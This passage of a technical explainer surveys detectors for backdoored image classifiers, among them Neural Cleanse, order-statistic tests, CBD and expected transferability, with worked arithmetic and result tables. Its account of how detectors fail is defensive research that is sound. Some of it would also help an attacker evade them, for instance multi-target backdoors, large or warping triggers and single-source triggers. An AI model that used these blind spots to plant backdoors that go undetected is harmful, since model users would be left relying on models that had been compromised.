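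With ten classes there are 90 pairs. If a single draw from the null distribution had a one in 1,000 chance of reaching r_max, p would be 1 − 0.999^90, or 8.6%, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so the user would not report a backdoor. At one in 10,000, p would be 0.9%, and the user would report one. The threshold should also fix the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the actual rate depends on how well the Gamma curve fits and how much the pairs violate the assumption of independence, since many of them share images and a target class.

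Pairs of classes that the classifier already confuses would still cause false alarms, so the test applies the correction described earlier. It uses r = 1/(d + d₀), where d₀ is the extra distance the user estimates from the fitted polynomial. If a cat–dog pair has d = 0.5 and d₀ = 0.3, its reciprocal drops from 2.0 to 1.25. A pair with no initial errors has d₀ = 0, so its reciprocal doesn't change.

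### Too few classes, or too many targets

Both rules need enough classes without a backdoor to show what is normal. The anomaly index deteriorates quickly as their number falls, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of smallest mask | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, one target | 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70, 75 | 61 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Alarm |
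| Five classes, one target | 12, 40, 55, 60, 80 | 55 | 15 | 1.93 | Missed |
| Five classes, two targets | 12, 15, 40, 55, 80 | 40 | 25 | 0.76 | Missed |

In the five-class case with one target, the smallest mask is less than a third the size of the next one, yet the index stays just under the threshold. The result depends on the MAD, which here is the distance between 40 and 55. Two runs of the same search can easily differ by more than 1, and if this search had returned 41 instead of 40, the MAD would be 14, the index would be 2.07, and the user would report a backdoor.

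The test can also raise a false alarm. Five clean classes with mask sizes of 50, 58, 60, 61 and 63 have a MAD of only 2, so the smallest gets an index of 3.4 and is flagged, although it is only a sixth smaller than the median. This happens because the index measures distance from the median relative to the spread across classes, and a handful of classes can have similar mask sizes by chance.

With two targets among five classes, the small masks also shift the median and MAD they are measured against, lowering the median from 55 to 40 and raising the MAD from 15 to 25. More classes would solve this. If a second target with a mask of 15 replaced the mask of 52 in the ten-class example, the median and MAD would not change, and the smallest mask would still score 6.0. The index fails when targets make up about half of the classes, or somewhat less if the other classes' masks vary widely in size.

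The order-statistic test works better with few classes because it uses pairs of classes. With five classes, it has 20 reciprocals and uses 16 of them for the null distribution, while the anomaly index has only five masks. But the test works poorly when there is a second target class, because it sets aside only K − 1 pairs. If an attacker planted two backdoors with different targets, each working on images from all the other classes, eight of the 20 pairs would have a backdoor. The test would set aside four and treat the other four as normal. Xiang and colleagues found in 2022 that, on ten five-class problems, the test detected all ten single-target attacks but none of the ten two-target attacks. The MAD rule, applied to the same kind of perturbation, detected six and two, respectively.

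With two classes, the anomaly index stops depending on the masks at all. Let their sizes be a and b, with a < b:

The median is (a + b)/2, so both sizes lie (b − a)/2 from it, and the MAD is also (b − a)/2.

Both indices are therefore [(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 · (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67.

Masks of sizes 12 and 75 both score 0.67, and so do masks of sizes 60 and 61. As Qiu and colleagues point out, Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model as clean, whether or not it has a backdoor. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any value below 0.67 would flag every two-class model.

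The order-statistic test also fails with two classes. Two classes make two ordered pairs, and the test sets one aside, leaving a single number from which to estimate the two parameters of the Gamma distribution.

A better formula for comparing the two mask sizes would not solve this problem. Suppose a classifier sorts medical scans into "healthy" and "diseased", and the search finds a mask of size 12 for "diseased" and 75 for "healthy". The difference could come from a backdoor, or it could arise because a small dark spot is enough to make a healthy scan look diseased, while making a diseased scan look healthy means covering every sign of disease. With eight more classes, the user could see how much mask sizes normally vary, but with two there are no other masks to compare. An attacker may also have planted a backdoor in each direction, in which case both masks would be small and neither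 would stand out.

### Why a fixed cut-off on size doesn't work

If comparing classes fails, the user could instead choose a size threshold in advance and flag any class whose reverse-engineered trigger is smaller. The user would then judge each class separately, so the number of classes would not matter.

A fixed cut-off for mask size works poorly because mask sizes depend on the images. A patch that covers 1% of a 32×32 image has about 10 pixels, while one that covers 1% of a 96×96 image has about 92. The masks that Neural Cleanse recovered for real target classes ranged in size from 12.0 for handwritten digits to 574.2 for one of the face-recognition networks. A cut-off of 20 would have caught the digit and traffic-sign backdoors but missed those in all four face-recognition networks. A cut-off of 600 would have caught all six, but 600 pixels is more than half of a 32×32 image, so it would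 flag nearly every class of a small-image classifier.

Dividing by the number of pixels solves only part of the problem, because the size also depends on how different the classes look, what architecture the network has and how the vendor trained it. None of these has a simple conversion factor.

Xiang and colleagues tested this directly in their 2022 paper. They made 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10 and 20 from each of five other datasets, and trained classifiers with and without backdoors on each problem. For every dataset, they plotted two histograms of each detection statistic, one for the target classes and one for the rest. The statistics included the L1 norm of the mask, the L2 norm of the additive perturbation, and a cosine similarity.

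Within a dataset, the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the cosine similarity each generally separated the target classes from the others. Mask size is therefore informative about backdoors even in two-class problems, and someone with clean and backdoored classifiers for the same dataset could have set a good threshold. But no single threshold on any of the three measures worked across datasets. Masks were commonly larger for the 96×96 photographs of STL-10 than for the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10, in both target and non-target classes. Both sets of classifiers were 18-layer ResNets, so architecture cannot explain the difference.

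Published detection rates can hide this difficulty. In the 2023 comparison, K-Arm, the search scheduler described earlier, caught 82.8% of backdoors on average, compared with 67.8% for Neural Cleanse. But K-Arm needs a threshold, and Xiang and colleagues tuned it for each dataset to catch the most backdoors with 5% false alarms, which a user without clean classifiers cannot do.

### Comparing what the perturbations do

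The cosine similarity in those histograms comes from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which compares what two perturbations do inside the network rather than how large they are. One perturbation works on many images, and the other is made for a single image. If class k is the target, both should exploit the same backdoor, so the network should respond to them in much the same way.

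For each class k, the user carries out these steps:

1. Find one small patch that changes the predicted class of images outside k, to any other class, while leaving images of class k where they are. This is the universal perturbation.
2. For each image outside k, find a separate small patch that sends that image to k.
3. Put each patch into the image in turn, and record the values in the network's second-to-last layer. This gives two lists of numbers for each image, z₁ for the universal patch and z₂ for the image's own patch.
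4. Calculate the cosine similarity, cos(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖), which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. Take a percentile of the similarities over all the images, such as the median, and flag class k if it reaches a threshold.

The comparison is informative because the universal patch does not have to send images to k. In a backdoored network, the easiest way for the patch to change the predicted class of many images at once is to imitate the trigger, which sends them all to k. Without a backdoor, each image tends to move to whichever other class it already resembles most, and the network responds differently than it does to a patch aimed at k.

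In the original tests, Wang and colleagues used only two to five clean images per class. With a threshold of 0.7, the method correctly identified 82 of 85 backdoored networks and 84 of 85 clean ones, compared with 48 and 54 for Neural Cleanse on the same networks. The threshold did not need to be exact. With the median as the summary, any value from 0.54 to 0.896 detected over 76.5% of the backdoored networks and correctly classified over 82% of the clean ones.

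These tests did not cover the conditions under which the statistic shifts. They used three standard architectures (VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet), all with ReLU activations, and every task had at least nine classes.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and two lists with no negative entries have a cosine similarity between 0 and 1. With leaky ReLU, which lets small negative values through, the similarity can fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Xiang and colleagues observed in 2022 that this can greatly change the null distribution, and therefore the right threshold. They also give sigmoid as an example of a function that allows negative values, but its outputs are always positive. Sigmoid could still shift the statistic, because lists of similar positive numbers have a cosine similarity close to 1 whatever the images contain.

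In a two-class problem, any patch that changes an image's predicted class must change it to the same other class. The universal patch and the image's own patch both do this, so the network responds to them similarly even if nobody planted a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues trained clean classifiers on two, four, six, eight and ten classes from CIFAR-10 and found that the average cosine similarity generally fell as the number of classes rose. A threshold chosen on ten-class networks would therefore be too low for two classes and would tend to cause false alarms.

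Wang and colleagues suggest that users who don't want to set a threshold by hand can apply the MAD to the similarity scores. With two classes, applying it to one summary score per class would again always give an index of 0.67.

### Training one's own reference models

The remaining option is to train the missing reference models. In CBD (certified backdoor detector), the user trains "shadow models" on a small clean dataset, with the same architecture as the suspect network. These models may be too inaccurate for the real task, but the user needs them only to set a threshold. This avoids the usual objection that anyone who can train a good clean classifier doesn't need the suspect one.

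CBD computes a statistic called the local dominant probability instead of reconstructing a trigger. This statistic measures whether random noise tends to push images from different classes towards the same class. The user picks one correctly classified image from each class, makes many noisy copies of each (1,024 in the experiments), and records the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. They then average each class's share over all the images, and the largest average is the local dominant probability.

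If a four-class network assigns every noisy copy to the original image's class, each class has an average share of 0.25, so the statistic is 0.25. If a backdoor makes the network assign 40% of the noisy copies from each of the first three classes to class 4, along with all the copies of the class 4 image, the average share for class 4 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55. Xiang and colleagues expect this shift from a trigger that is both small and robust. Such a trigger moves an image only slightly and still works when noise is added, so some noisy copies of the original image will also land in the region that the network assigns to class 4.

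The user calibrates the threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks a new value among values from known cases. They compute the statistic for each of the N shadow models and count how many have a lower value than the suspect network. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, CBD raises an alarm if at least 95 of them have a lower value.

Poorly trained shadow models sometimes have very large values, which push the threshold up and make the detector miss attacks. CBD can therefore treat the m largest values as outliers. With 100 shadow models and m set to 20, the suspect network's value has to exceed those of only 76 shadow models for the detector to flag it. On three datasets and three kinds of trigger, this raised the average detection rate from 77.2% to 88.9%.

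In exchange for the training, the user gets two mathematical guarantees. CBD is certain to detect a backdoor if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest Euclidean distance by which the trigger moves any of the selected images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the threshold from the shadow models. After the attacker adds the trigger, some share of each image's noisy copies still go to the target class. The trigger's robustness, π, is the lowest such share. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 1.14, the value used for CIFAR-10, and invented values of 0.4 for s and 0.95 for π, the guarantee covers triggers with Δ below about 2.2. A 3×3 colour patch can move an image by up to 5.2 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the guarantee does not cover many patch triggers.

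The experiments show the same limit. With m at 20, CBD detected 75% of BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee covered only 25% of them. For the faint chessboard trigger, both figures were 100%. The user can't check the inequality for a particular classifier because they don't know Δ or π. If the detector doesn't flag the classifier, they can conclude that any single-target backdoor in it has a trigger too large or too fragile to satisfy the inequality.

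The second guarantee limits false alarms. It assumes that shadow models tend to score higher than properly trained clean classifiers, which Xiang and colleagues found on all four datasets they checked. With many shadow models and no outliers removed, the bound on the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen 5%. Removing a fifth of the values raises the bound to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%. At this setting there were still no false alarms on traffic signs and house numbers, but on CIFAR-10 the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 25% as detection improved.

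Whether a downstream user can meet the requirements depends mainly on how many images they have. The main experiments used 5,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, or 500 per class, while 20 per class are enough for many trigger searches. Xiang and colleagues also tried 100 per class. With a fifth of the shadow values removed, using fewer images lowered detection of patches on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 35%. Removing two-fifths raised it only to 60%. They report no results for 20 per class.

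The computation is less of an obstacle for small images. Ten shadow models gave an average detection rate of 87.8%, compared with 88.9% for 100, and a user with one graphics processor could train ten small networks. Large images and deep networks would need much more computation. CBD also does not cover attacks with several triggers or targets, and it missed WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image.

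A two-class classifier is a harder case than these figures suggest. CBD compares the suspect network with other networks, so unlike the anomaly index it does not need many classes, but all four datasets in its experiments had at least ten. Its published rule for choosing the noise level would also need changing. Xiang and colleagues increase the noise until, on average, the shadow models assign fewer than 10% of the noisy copies to the original image's class. With two classes, that average falls only to about 50% even when noise completely hides the image, because a network that ignores the image will be right about one class as often as it is wrong about the other. The user could therefore keep adding noise without ever reaching the 10% threshold.

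## Judging each class on its own: the expected transferability test

With a two-class classifier, the user has only two trigger sizes and no others to compare them with. In 2022, Xiang and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't use the sizes. The user finds the smallest change to one image that makes the classifier switch its answer, then applies it to other images of the same class. In a clean classifier, a change fitted to one image should seldom work on most of the others. If the other class is a backdoor target, the smallest change usually resembles the trigger, so it should work on nearly all of them.

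The expected transferability (ET) of a class is the probability that a minimal perturbation that changes the predicted class of one of its images also changes that of another. The user reports a backdoor if this probability is above 1/2. A probability lies between 0 and 1 whether the images are small handwritten digits or large photographs, so one threshold could in principle work for every task.

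### An earlier test that needed example models

Others had already noticed that perturbations transfer between images more easily in backdoored networks than in clean ones. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, made a perturbation for each of n images, added each one to all n images, and recorded the "fool rate", the share of the n² combinations in which the predicted class changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the fool rate was 0.08 for a clean convolutional network and between 0.30 and 0.81 for four backdoored ones.

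Huster and Ekwedike searched for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed strength limit. Even in clean networks, very weak perturbations change almost no predictions and very strong ones change almost all of them, so a fool rate is hard to interpret without knowing what a clean network would score at the same strength. They therefore measured transfer at many strengths and trained a simple classifier on the results from networks they knew to be clean or backdoored.

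On the TrojAI benchmark, the detector needed only one clean and one backdoored example network to rank a random backdoored network above a random clean one more than 80% of the time. Calibrating the detector on one round of the competition and testing it on another gave figures from 68% to 88%. But a downstream user has no labelled example networks.

ET removes the strength setting. The budget for each image is the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction for that image, so the classifier determines the scale.

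### The definitions

Let f(x) be the class that the network predicts for image x. The minimal perturbation v*(x) is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖ subject to f(x + v) ≠ f(x)

where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean norm. A real search seldom finds the exact minimum. Xiang and colleagues allow for this with a number ε, the amount by which a perturbation may exceed the minimum. The ε-solution set of x contains every perturbation that flips x and is within ε of the smallest possible size:

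V_ε(x) = {v : f(x + v) ≠ f(x) and ‖v‖ ≤ ‖v*(x)‖ + ε}

The ε-transferable set of x contains the images with the same predicted class that at least one of those perturbations also flips:

T_ε(x) = {y : f(y) = f(x), and f(y + v) ≠ f(y) for some v in V_ε(x)}

ET is then the probability that one random image lies in the transferable set of another. If X and Y are independent random images from class i,

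ET_i = P(Y ∈ T_ε(X))

The user tests whether class 1 is a target by measuring ET on images of class 0, because its trigger would make the classifier mislabel those images as class 1.

Transfer can work in one direction only. Suppose image x is far from the boundary between the classes and image y is close to it. A perturbation large enough to flip x may well flip y too, but the small perturbation that flips y doesn't flip x. Then y is in the transferable set of x, but x isn't in the transferable set of y.

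ET cannot fall as ε grows, because a larger ε only adds perturbations to the solution sets. With a very large ε, the sets would include perturbations that overwhelm any image, and even a clean class would have an ET close to 1. The test therefore needs a search that gets reasonably close to the minimum, which Xiang and colleagues say existing methods usually do.

### Counting pairs of images

The threshold of 1/2 comes from an identity. Take two random images X and Y from the same class. Let P_MT be the probability that transfer is mutual, meaning that each image is in the other's transferable set, and let P_NT be the probability that there is no transfer in either direction. By inclusion-exclusion,

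P(Y ∈ T_ε(X)) + P(X ∈ T_ε(Y)) = P(at least one direction) + P(both directions)

X and Y come from the same distribution, so the two probabilities on the left are equal, and each is ET. On the right, the probability of at least one direction is 1 − P_NT, and the probability of both is P_MT. So 2·ET = 1 − P_NT + P_MT, or

ET = 1/2 + 1/2 (P_MT − P_NT)

ET is above 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. Pairs with transfer in only one direction don't affect whether ET is above or below 1/2. This is a theorem that holds for any classifier, clean or backdoored.

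Two invented examples with four images each show the arithmetic.

| Image | Little transfer: images flipped | Share of the other three | Much transfer: images flipped | Share of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | B, C, D | 1 |
| B | none | 0 | A, C, D | 1 |
| C | none | 0 | A, D | 2/3 |
| D | C | 1/3 | A, B, C | 1 |
| Average (ET) | | 1/6 | | 11/12 |

Four images make six pairs. In the example with little transfer, A's perturbations flip B and D's flip C, both in one direction only, and the other four pairs have no transfer. P_MT is 0 and P_NT is 4/6, so the formula gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which agrees with the table. In the other example, transfer is mutual in every pair except B and C, where B's perturbations flip C but not the reverse. P_MT is 5/6 and P_NT is 0, so ET is 1/2 + 5/12 = 11/12.

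A third arrangement gives an average exactly at the threshold. Suppose A's perturbation flips B, C and D, B's flips C and D, C's flips D, and D's flips none of the others. The shares are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which average 1/2. This happens when every image needs the same kind of change but in a different amount, so each perturbation flips all the images that need less and none that need more.

The identity explains what an ET above or below 1/2 means, but the user also needs ET to be below 1/2 for clean classes and above 1/2 for target classes. The arguments for these two claims rely partly on proof and partly on observation.

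### Why a clean class should stay at or below 1/2

Mutual transfer becomes rare as ε shrinks, and this can be proved in a few lines. Suppose X and Y are mutually transferable. Then some v in V_ε(X) flips Y. Because v flips Y, it is at least as large as Y's minimal perturbation, and because it is in V_ε(X), it exceeds X's minimal perturbation by no more than ε:

‖v*(Y)‖ ≤ ‖v‖ ≤ ‖v*(X)‖ + ε

The same argument works with X and Y swapped, so the sizes of their minimal perturbations differ by at most ε. If those sizes have a continuous distribution, the probability that two random images have sizes within ε of each other falls to zero as ε does. For example, if the sizes were spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.2 and ε were 0.05, at most 9.75% of pairs could be mutually transferable.

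If P_MT were exactly zero, ET could not exceed 1/2. But a real search has some error, so P_MT is slightly above zero. ET then stays at or below 1/2 only if P_NT is at least as large as P_MT, which no theorem guarantees.

The test can fail on a linear classifier. Because the boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation that crosses it has the same direction for every image and varies only in length. For any two images, the perturbation for at least one therefore transfers to the other, which makes P_NT zero and ET equal to 1/2 + P_MT/2. With any search error, a clean linear classifier would have an ET slightly above the threshold.

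Deep networks have more complicated boundaries, and the best direction for one image tends to work poorly for another. The test depends on this being true of most pairs of images. If P_NT is at least 1/2, ET can't exceed 1/2 for any ε, because P_MT and P_NT sum to at most 1.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on six clean classifiers. For each classifier, they took 50 pairs of images and searched for three perturbations per pair: one for each image alone, and one that flips both. They then divided the size of the joint perturbation by the larger of the two individual sizes. If either image's own perturbation also flipped the other image, it would also work as the joint perturbation, and the ratio would be about 1. The ratio was above 1 for most pairs, which suggests that neither image's perturbation transferred to the other.

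This is good evidence that P_NT is usually large, but a ratio only slightly above 1 may reflect search error, or a pair that would count as transferable once ε is taken into account. The estimated proportion is also rough because it comes from only fifty pairs. If the true share were close to half, the estimate could be off by 14 percentage points.

On some tasks, a clean classifier would probably also break the pattern. In the medical scans from earlier, a small dark spot makes a healthy scan look diseased. If the same spot in the same place works on most healthy scans, the perturbation for one scan will flip most of the others, and ET will be high although nobody attacked the classifier. ET measures whether the same small change can move many images into a class, but it doesn't show whether an attacker caused this.

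### A case with an exact solution

Xiang and colleagues show that, for a simplified problem, 1/2 is the exact upper bound when there is no attack. The reason can be seen in a two-dimensional version of the problem.

Suppose each image is a point in a plane. Class 0 lies along the horizontal axis and class 1 along the vertical axis, and the classifier assigns each point to the nearer axis. The boundaries are then the two diagonals through the origin.

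The shortest way to move an image of class 0 from (a, 0), with a positive, to a diagonal is a/2 towards the origin and a/2 up or down. An arbitrarily small further push then takes it across. The same change moves another image of class 0 from (b, 0) to (b − a/2, ±a/2). That image changes class only if |b − a/2| is no more than a/2, which means b lies between 0 and a.

An image's perturbation therefore flips only images that are on the same side of the origin and closer to it. Transfer between two images is never mutual, because it goes in exactly one direction if they are on the same side and doesn't occur if they are on opposite sides.

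Let G(0) be the probability that a random image of class 0 lies on the negative side. Two images are on the same side with probability G(0)² + (1 − G(0))², and ET is half of that:

ET = 1/2 − G(0) + G(0)²

If all the images are on one side, G(0) is 0 or 1 and ET is exactly 1/2. If a tenth are on the negative side, ET is 0.41. If they are evenly split, ET is 1/4, its lowest possible value.

The bound also holds in higher dimensions. The perturbation for an image at point a flips only the images inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to a. Any other point in that ball is closer to the origin than a is, so two different images can't each lie in the other's ball. So P_MT is again zero, and ET is at most 1/2.

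This assumes that the search finds the exact minimum and that images lie on perpendicular axes, which real images don't. But the model does provide a reason to choose 1/2 rather than another number, since under its assumptions a clean classifier can reach that value but can't exceed it. Fixed thresholds in other detectors often rest on experiments alone. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which describes a detector for language models, compares classes when there are enough of them and otherwise uses a fixed threshold. It justifies that threshold on the grounds that a range of values gives good detection.

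### Why a target class should be above 1/2

Suppose class 1 is the target of an additive trigger v₀ that flips every image of class 0. If the norm of v₀ is at most ε, then ET is exactly 1. For any image X in class 0, the norm of v₀ exceeds the minimum needed to flip X by at most ε, because the norm itself is at most ε. The trigger therefore belongs to the solution set of every image in the class. Since it also flips every other image in the class, all pairs are mutually transferable, so P_MT is 1 and P_NT is 0.

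This is a theorem, but its condition is very restrictive. It applies only to triggers no larger than ε, which is supposed to be small, and even the faint chessboard trigger described earlier has a norm of about 0.46.

The same argument applies to any pattern that sets off the backdoor, not just the attacker's trigger. The 2020 chessboard experiment showed that such a pattern can be much smaller than the trigger. The pattern also doesn't have to work on every image. If a pattern no larger than ε flips a share s of the images, then any two images that it flips are mutually transferable, so ET is at least s². For s = 0.8, this gives 0.64, which is above the threshold.

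The pattern can also be larger than ε. It belongs to the solution set of any image X that it flips if its norm is at most ‖v*(X)‖ + ε, where v*(X) is the image's minimal perturbation. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the trigger has a norm of 0.46 and flips every image. It then belongs to the solution set of every image whose minimal perturbation has a norm of at least 0.36. If 80% of the images meet that condition, ET is at least 0.8.

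The guarantee no longer holds when most images can be misclassified with a perturbation far smaller than any pattern that activates the backdoor. The search will then find these ordinary adversarial perturbations first. Because each is fitted to a single image, they may transfer poorly, and ET could be low even though the backdoor works perfectly. A large trigger can therefore evade this test if the network is easy to fool one image at a time and hasn't learned a smaller substitute for the trigger.

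The proof that mutual transfer vanishes as ε shrinks holds with or without a backdoor, so with a perfect search, ET could not exceed 1/2 even for a target class. Suppose every image of class 0 flips once it has received enough of the trigger, but the norm needed varies from 0.08 to 0.12. The exact minimum for an image that needs 0.10 would flip the images that need less and leave the rest unchanged. This one-way transfer gives an ET of exactly 1/2.

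A little search error removes the problem. If ε is at least 0.04, every image's solution set includes an amount of the trigger that is enough for all the images, and ET rises to 1. In a clean class the same ε makes little difference if the minimal perturbations differ more widely in size and direction. So the test works when ε is large compared with the differences between images in an attacked class and small compared with those in a clean one. Gradient searches move in steps and usually overshoot a little, which provides some of the necessary error, but the user can't measure ε directly because the true minimum is unknown.

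For triggers the theorem doesn't cover, the support is experimental. In their two-class tests, Xiang and colleagues found that ET exceeded 1/2 for most of the backdoored classifiers. Experiments by Huster and Ekwedike also support the test for triggers that no single additive pattern can reproduce. One such trigger reflects the values of three chosen pixels around their averages, so a bright pixel becomes dark and a dark one bright. The fool rate was 0.79 in the convolutional network with this trigger, about ten times the rate in the clean network. This is only indirect evidence about ET, because the experiments used perturbations of fixed strength on a ten-class task.

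### The algorithm

The user needs the classifier, some clean images from each class, and a patience parameter τ, a whole number that determines when to stop searching for new perturbations. The procedure for a two-class classifier is as follows.

1. Choose one class as the possible target and collect the N clean images of the other class.
2. Take one of these images, x, and start with an empty transferable set for it.
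3. Search from a random starting point for a small perturbation that flips x.
4. Add this perturbation to each of the other N − 1 images. Put every image whose predicted class changes into the transferable set of x, if it isn't there already.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until τ searches in a row have added nothing to the set.
6. Divide the size of the set by N − 1. The result is the share of the other images to which perturbations for x transfer.
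7. Do the same for all N images and average the shares. This average is the estimate of ET.
8. If it is above 1/2, report a backdoor and name the chosen class as the target.
9. Go back to step 1 with the classes swapped.

Suppose τ is 2 and the search for image A first returns a perturbation that also flips B and D. The second perturbation flips only B, so the set doesn't grow. The third flips C, so C joins the set and the count of unproductive searches returns to zero. If the fourth and fifth add nothing, the user stops with the set {B, C, D}.

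The search is repeated because, by definition, a perturbation transfers if at least one member of the solution set works on the other image, and a single search finds only one of possibly many members. More searches can therefore only raise the estimate. Stopping too early makes it too low, which may hide a backdoor but can't cause a false alarm. With a high τ, the searches find more of the transfers that exist in a target class, but also more of the accidental ones in a clean class.

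The counting identity also holds for the estimate: the average share equals 1/2 plus half the difference between the proportion of mutual pairs and the proportion of pairs with no transfer. The user can compute both proportions from the list of which images flip which others, and use them to distinguish cases with the same average. For example, an ET of 0.45 can arise when nearly all pairs have transfer in only one direction, or when 45% of the pairs are mutual and the other 55% have no transfer. The second case could arise if a trigger works on only part of the class.

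The published algorithm calls for random initialisation, but the appendix starts the additive search with a perturbation of zero. A gradient search that always starts at zero and has no other source of randomness will return the same perturbation every time. The transferable set would then stop growing after the first search, and the τ further searches would be wasted. Anyone reproducing the results can check which start Xiang and colleagues use in their released code. A new implementation can start each search from a random perturbation small enough not to change the image's predicted class by itself.

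The definition of ET doesn't specify how to find the perturbations. Xiang and colleagues use the two group searches described earlier, the additive search from their 2020 work and the patch search from Neural Cleanse, but apply them to one image at a time. This simplifies the stopping rule for the additive search, which now ends as soon as the one image is misclassified instead of when a required fraction of images is.

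### Patch triggers

For a patch, the user looks for a mask m and contents u that solve

minimise the sum of the mask values subject to f((1 − m) · x + m · u) ≠ f(x)

The solution set then contains every patch that flips x and has a mask sum within ε of the smallest possible. To test for transfer, the user pastes the same patch in the same position on the other images. The definition of ET, the counting identity and the threshold of 1/2 do not change.

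The theorem for target classes also holds for patch triggers, with ε measured in pixels. A 3×3 patch has a mask sum of 9, so if the patch always works and ε is at least 9, ET is 1. As before, a smaller ε can be enough if a typical image needs a patch of several pixels anyway.

The argument about clean classes assumed that the sizes of minimal perturbations vary continuously, so two images almost never need perturbations of the same size. But if mask values can only be 0 or 1, sizes are whole numbers of pixels, and ties are common. Two images that both need a six-pixel patch remain candidates for mutual transfer however small ε becomes. The search allows mask values between 0 and 1, which makes ties unlikely again, but it then approaches the optimum of a relaxed problem, which may not correspond to any patch an attacker would paste. The argument about clean classes therefore depends even more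 on the observation that perturbations do not transfer between most pairs of images.

The user can run the test once with each search to cover both kinds of trigger. An alarm from either run is a reason to distrust the classifier, but the second run adds another chance of a false alarm.

### More than two classes

With K classes, the user tests each class in turn. To test class t, they pool the clean images of every other class and treat the network as if it had only two outputs, "t" and "not t". A perturbation flips an image when it makes the network classify the image as t. Everything above then applies without change.

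The test evaluates each class without comparing it to the others, so additional target classes do not affect the result for the first. This is its advantage over the anomaly index and the order-statistic test, which can miss attacks with several target classes. However, running one test for each of the K classes gives K chances of a false alarm, and the rule does not correct for this.

Pooling works best when the trigger affects most of the other classes. In a ten-class network, suppose a trigger for class t works on images from r of the other nine classes, and the clean set has equally many images of each. The probability that two random images from the pool both come from affected classes is about (r/9)². If perturbations transferred only between such images, r would have to be at least 7 for ET to exceed 1/2. With six affected classes ET would be 0.44, and with one it would be about 0.01.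 ET would be higher in practice because some ordinary perturbations transfer and triggers often work on classes the attacker didn't choose. Even so, a backdoor with a single source class could easily go undetected.

A user worried about this can measure ET separately on the images of each source class and count an image as flipped only if its predicted class becomes t. This takes K(K − 1) tests, or 90 for ten classes, although each test involves fewer images.

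Some attacks make pooling useless, such as those in which one trigger sends each class to a different target, so that every target has only one source. *UMD* (2023) deals with these attacks by measuring whether a trigger found for one pair of classes also works on another pair. For example, the user finds a trigger that moves images from cats to dogs, then checks whether it also moves ships to trucks. In a clean network there is little reason for it to do so, but if one backdoor causes both misclassifications, the pattern that activates it for cats is likely to activate it for ships.

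## Running the transferability test: settings, results and cost

Xiang and colleagues (2022) tested ET on the same 145 two-class tasks, from six image datasets, that they used to compare detection statistics. They trained one clean classifier and one with an additive trigger for every task, plus one with a patch trigger for 105 of the tasks. Each attacked classifier had one or two backdoors. They inspected the classifiers with 20 clean images per class, set the patience τ to 4, and kept the threshold at 1/2 throughout.

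### Detections and false alarms

The table shows the results for additive triggers and for clean classifiers. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs, with 100 and 200 classes respectively.

| Dataset | Additive triggers detected | False alarms, additive search | False alarms, patch search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 6 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
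| STL-10 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| MNIST | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Total | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 | 14 of 145 |

The patch search detected 103 of the 105 classifiers with patch triggers (98.1%), including all 45 on CIFAR-10. The detection rate for additive triggers was 93.8%.

These results support the main claim for ET, that one threshold works for different kinds of images. The additive search raised no false alarms on any dataset, from small grey digits to 96×96 photographs, whereas no single cut-off on mask size, perturbation size or cosine similarity had worked for all six. The patch search's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% on STL-10 to 20% on TinyImageNet, but there were so few classifiers per dataset that chance could explain these differences.

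If the 145 clean classifiers were independent, the underlying false-alarm rate would probably be below about 2% for the additive search and between 6% and 16% for the patch search. The uncertainty is larger than this because the tasks overlap. Each CIFAR-10 class appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so one class with an unusual feature could cause several false alarms.

### A user has to run both searches

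Xiang and colleagues knew which kind of trigger each attacked classifier had and used the matching search. They report no results for the patch search on additive triggers or the additive search on patch triggers. A downstream user doesn't know the trigger type, so they have to run both searches to get the detection rates above.

A user who runs both searches would reject a classifier if either one raised an alarm. On the 145 clean classifiers, the patch search raised 14 false alarms and the additive search raised none, so this user would have wrongly rejected 9.7% of them. Running both could also have caught some of the nine additive triggers that the additive search missed.

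Running only the additive search would avoid the false alarms, but experiments with the same kind of search under an older decision rule suggest that it would miss most patches. Wang and colleagues included the pairwise additive search, with its order-statistic test, when they compared MM-BD with other detectors on ten-class CIFAR-10 classifiers. The additive search detected 93% to 100% of the additive triggers but only 13% to 23% of the patches. ET might do somewhat better on patches because it uses the perturbations differently, but it can't detect a backdoor that the search never activates.

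In the same experiments, combining detectors raised the false-alarm rate. The additive detector wrongly flagged 23.3% of 30 clean classifiers, and ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons, wrongly flagged 6.7%. When Wang and colleagues counted an alarm from either detector, the false-alarm rate was 33.3%.

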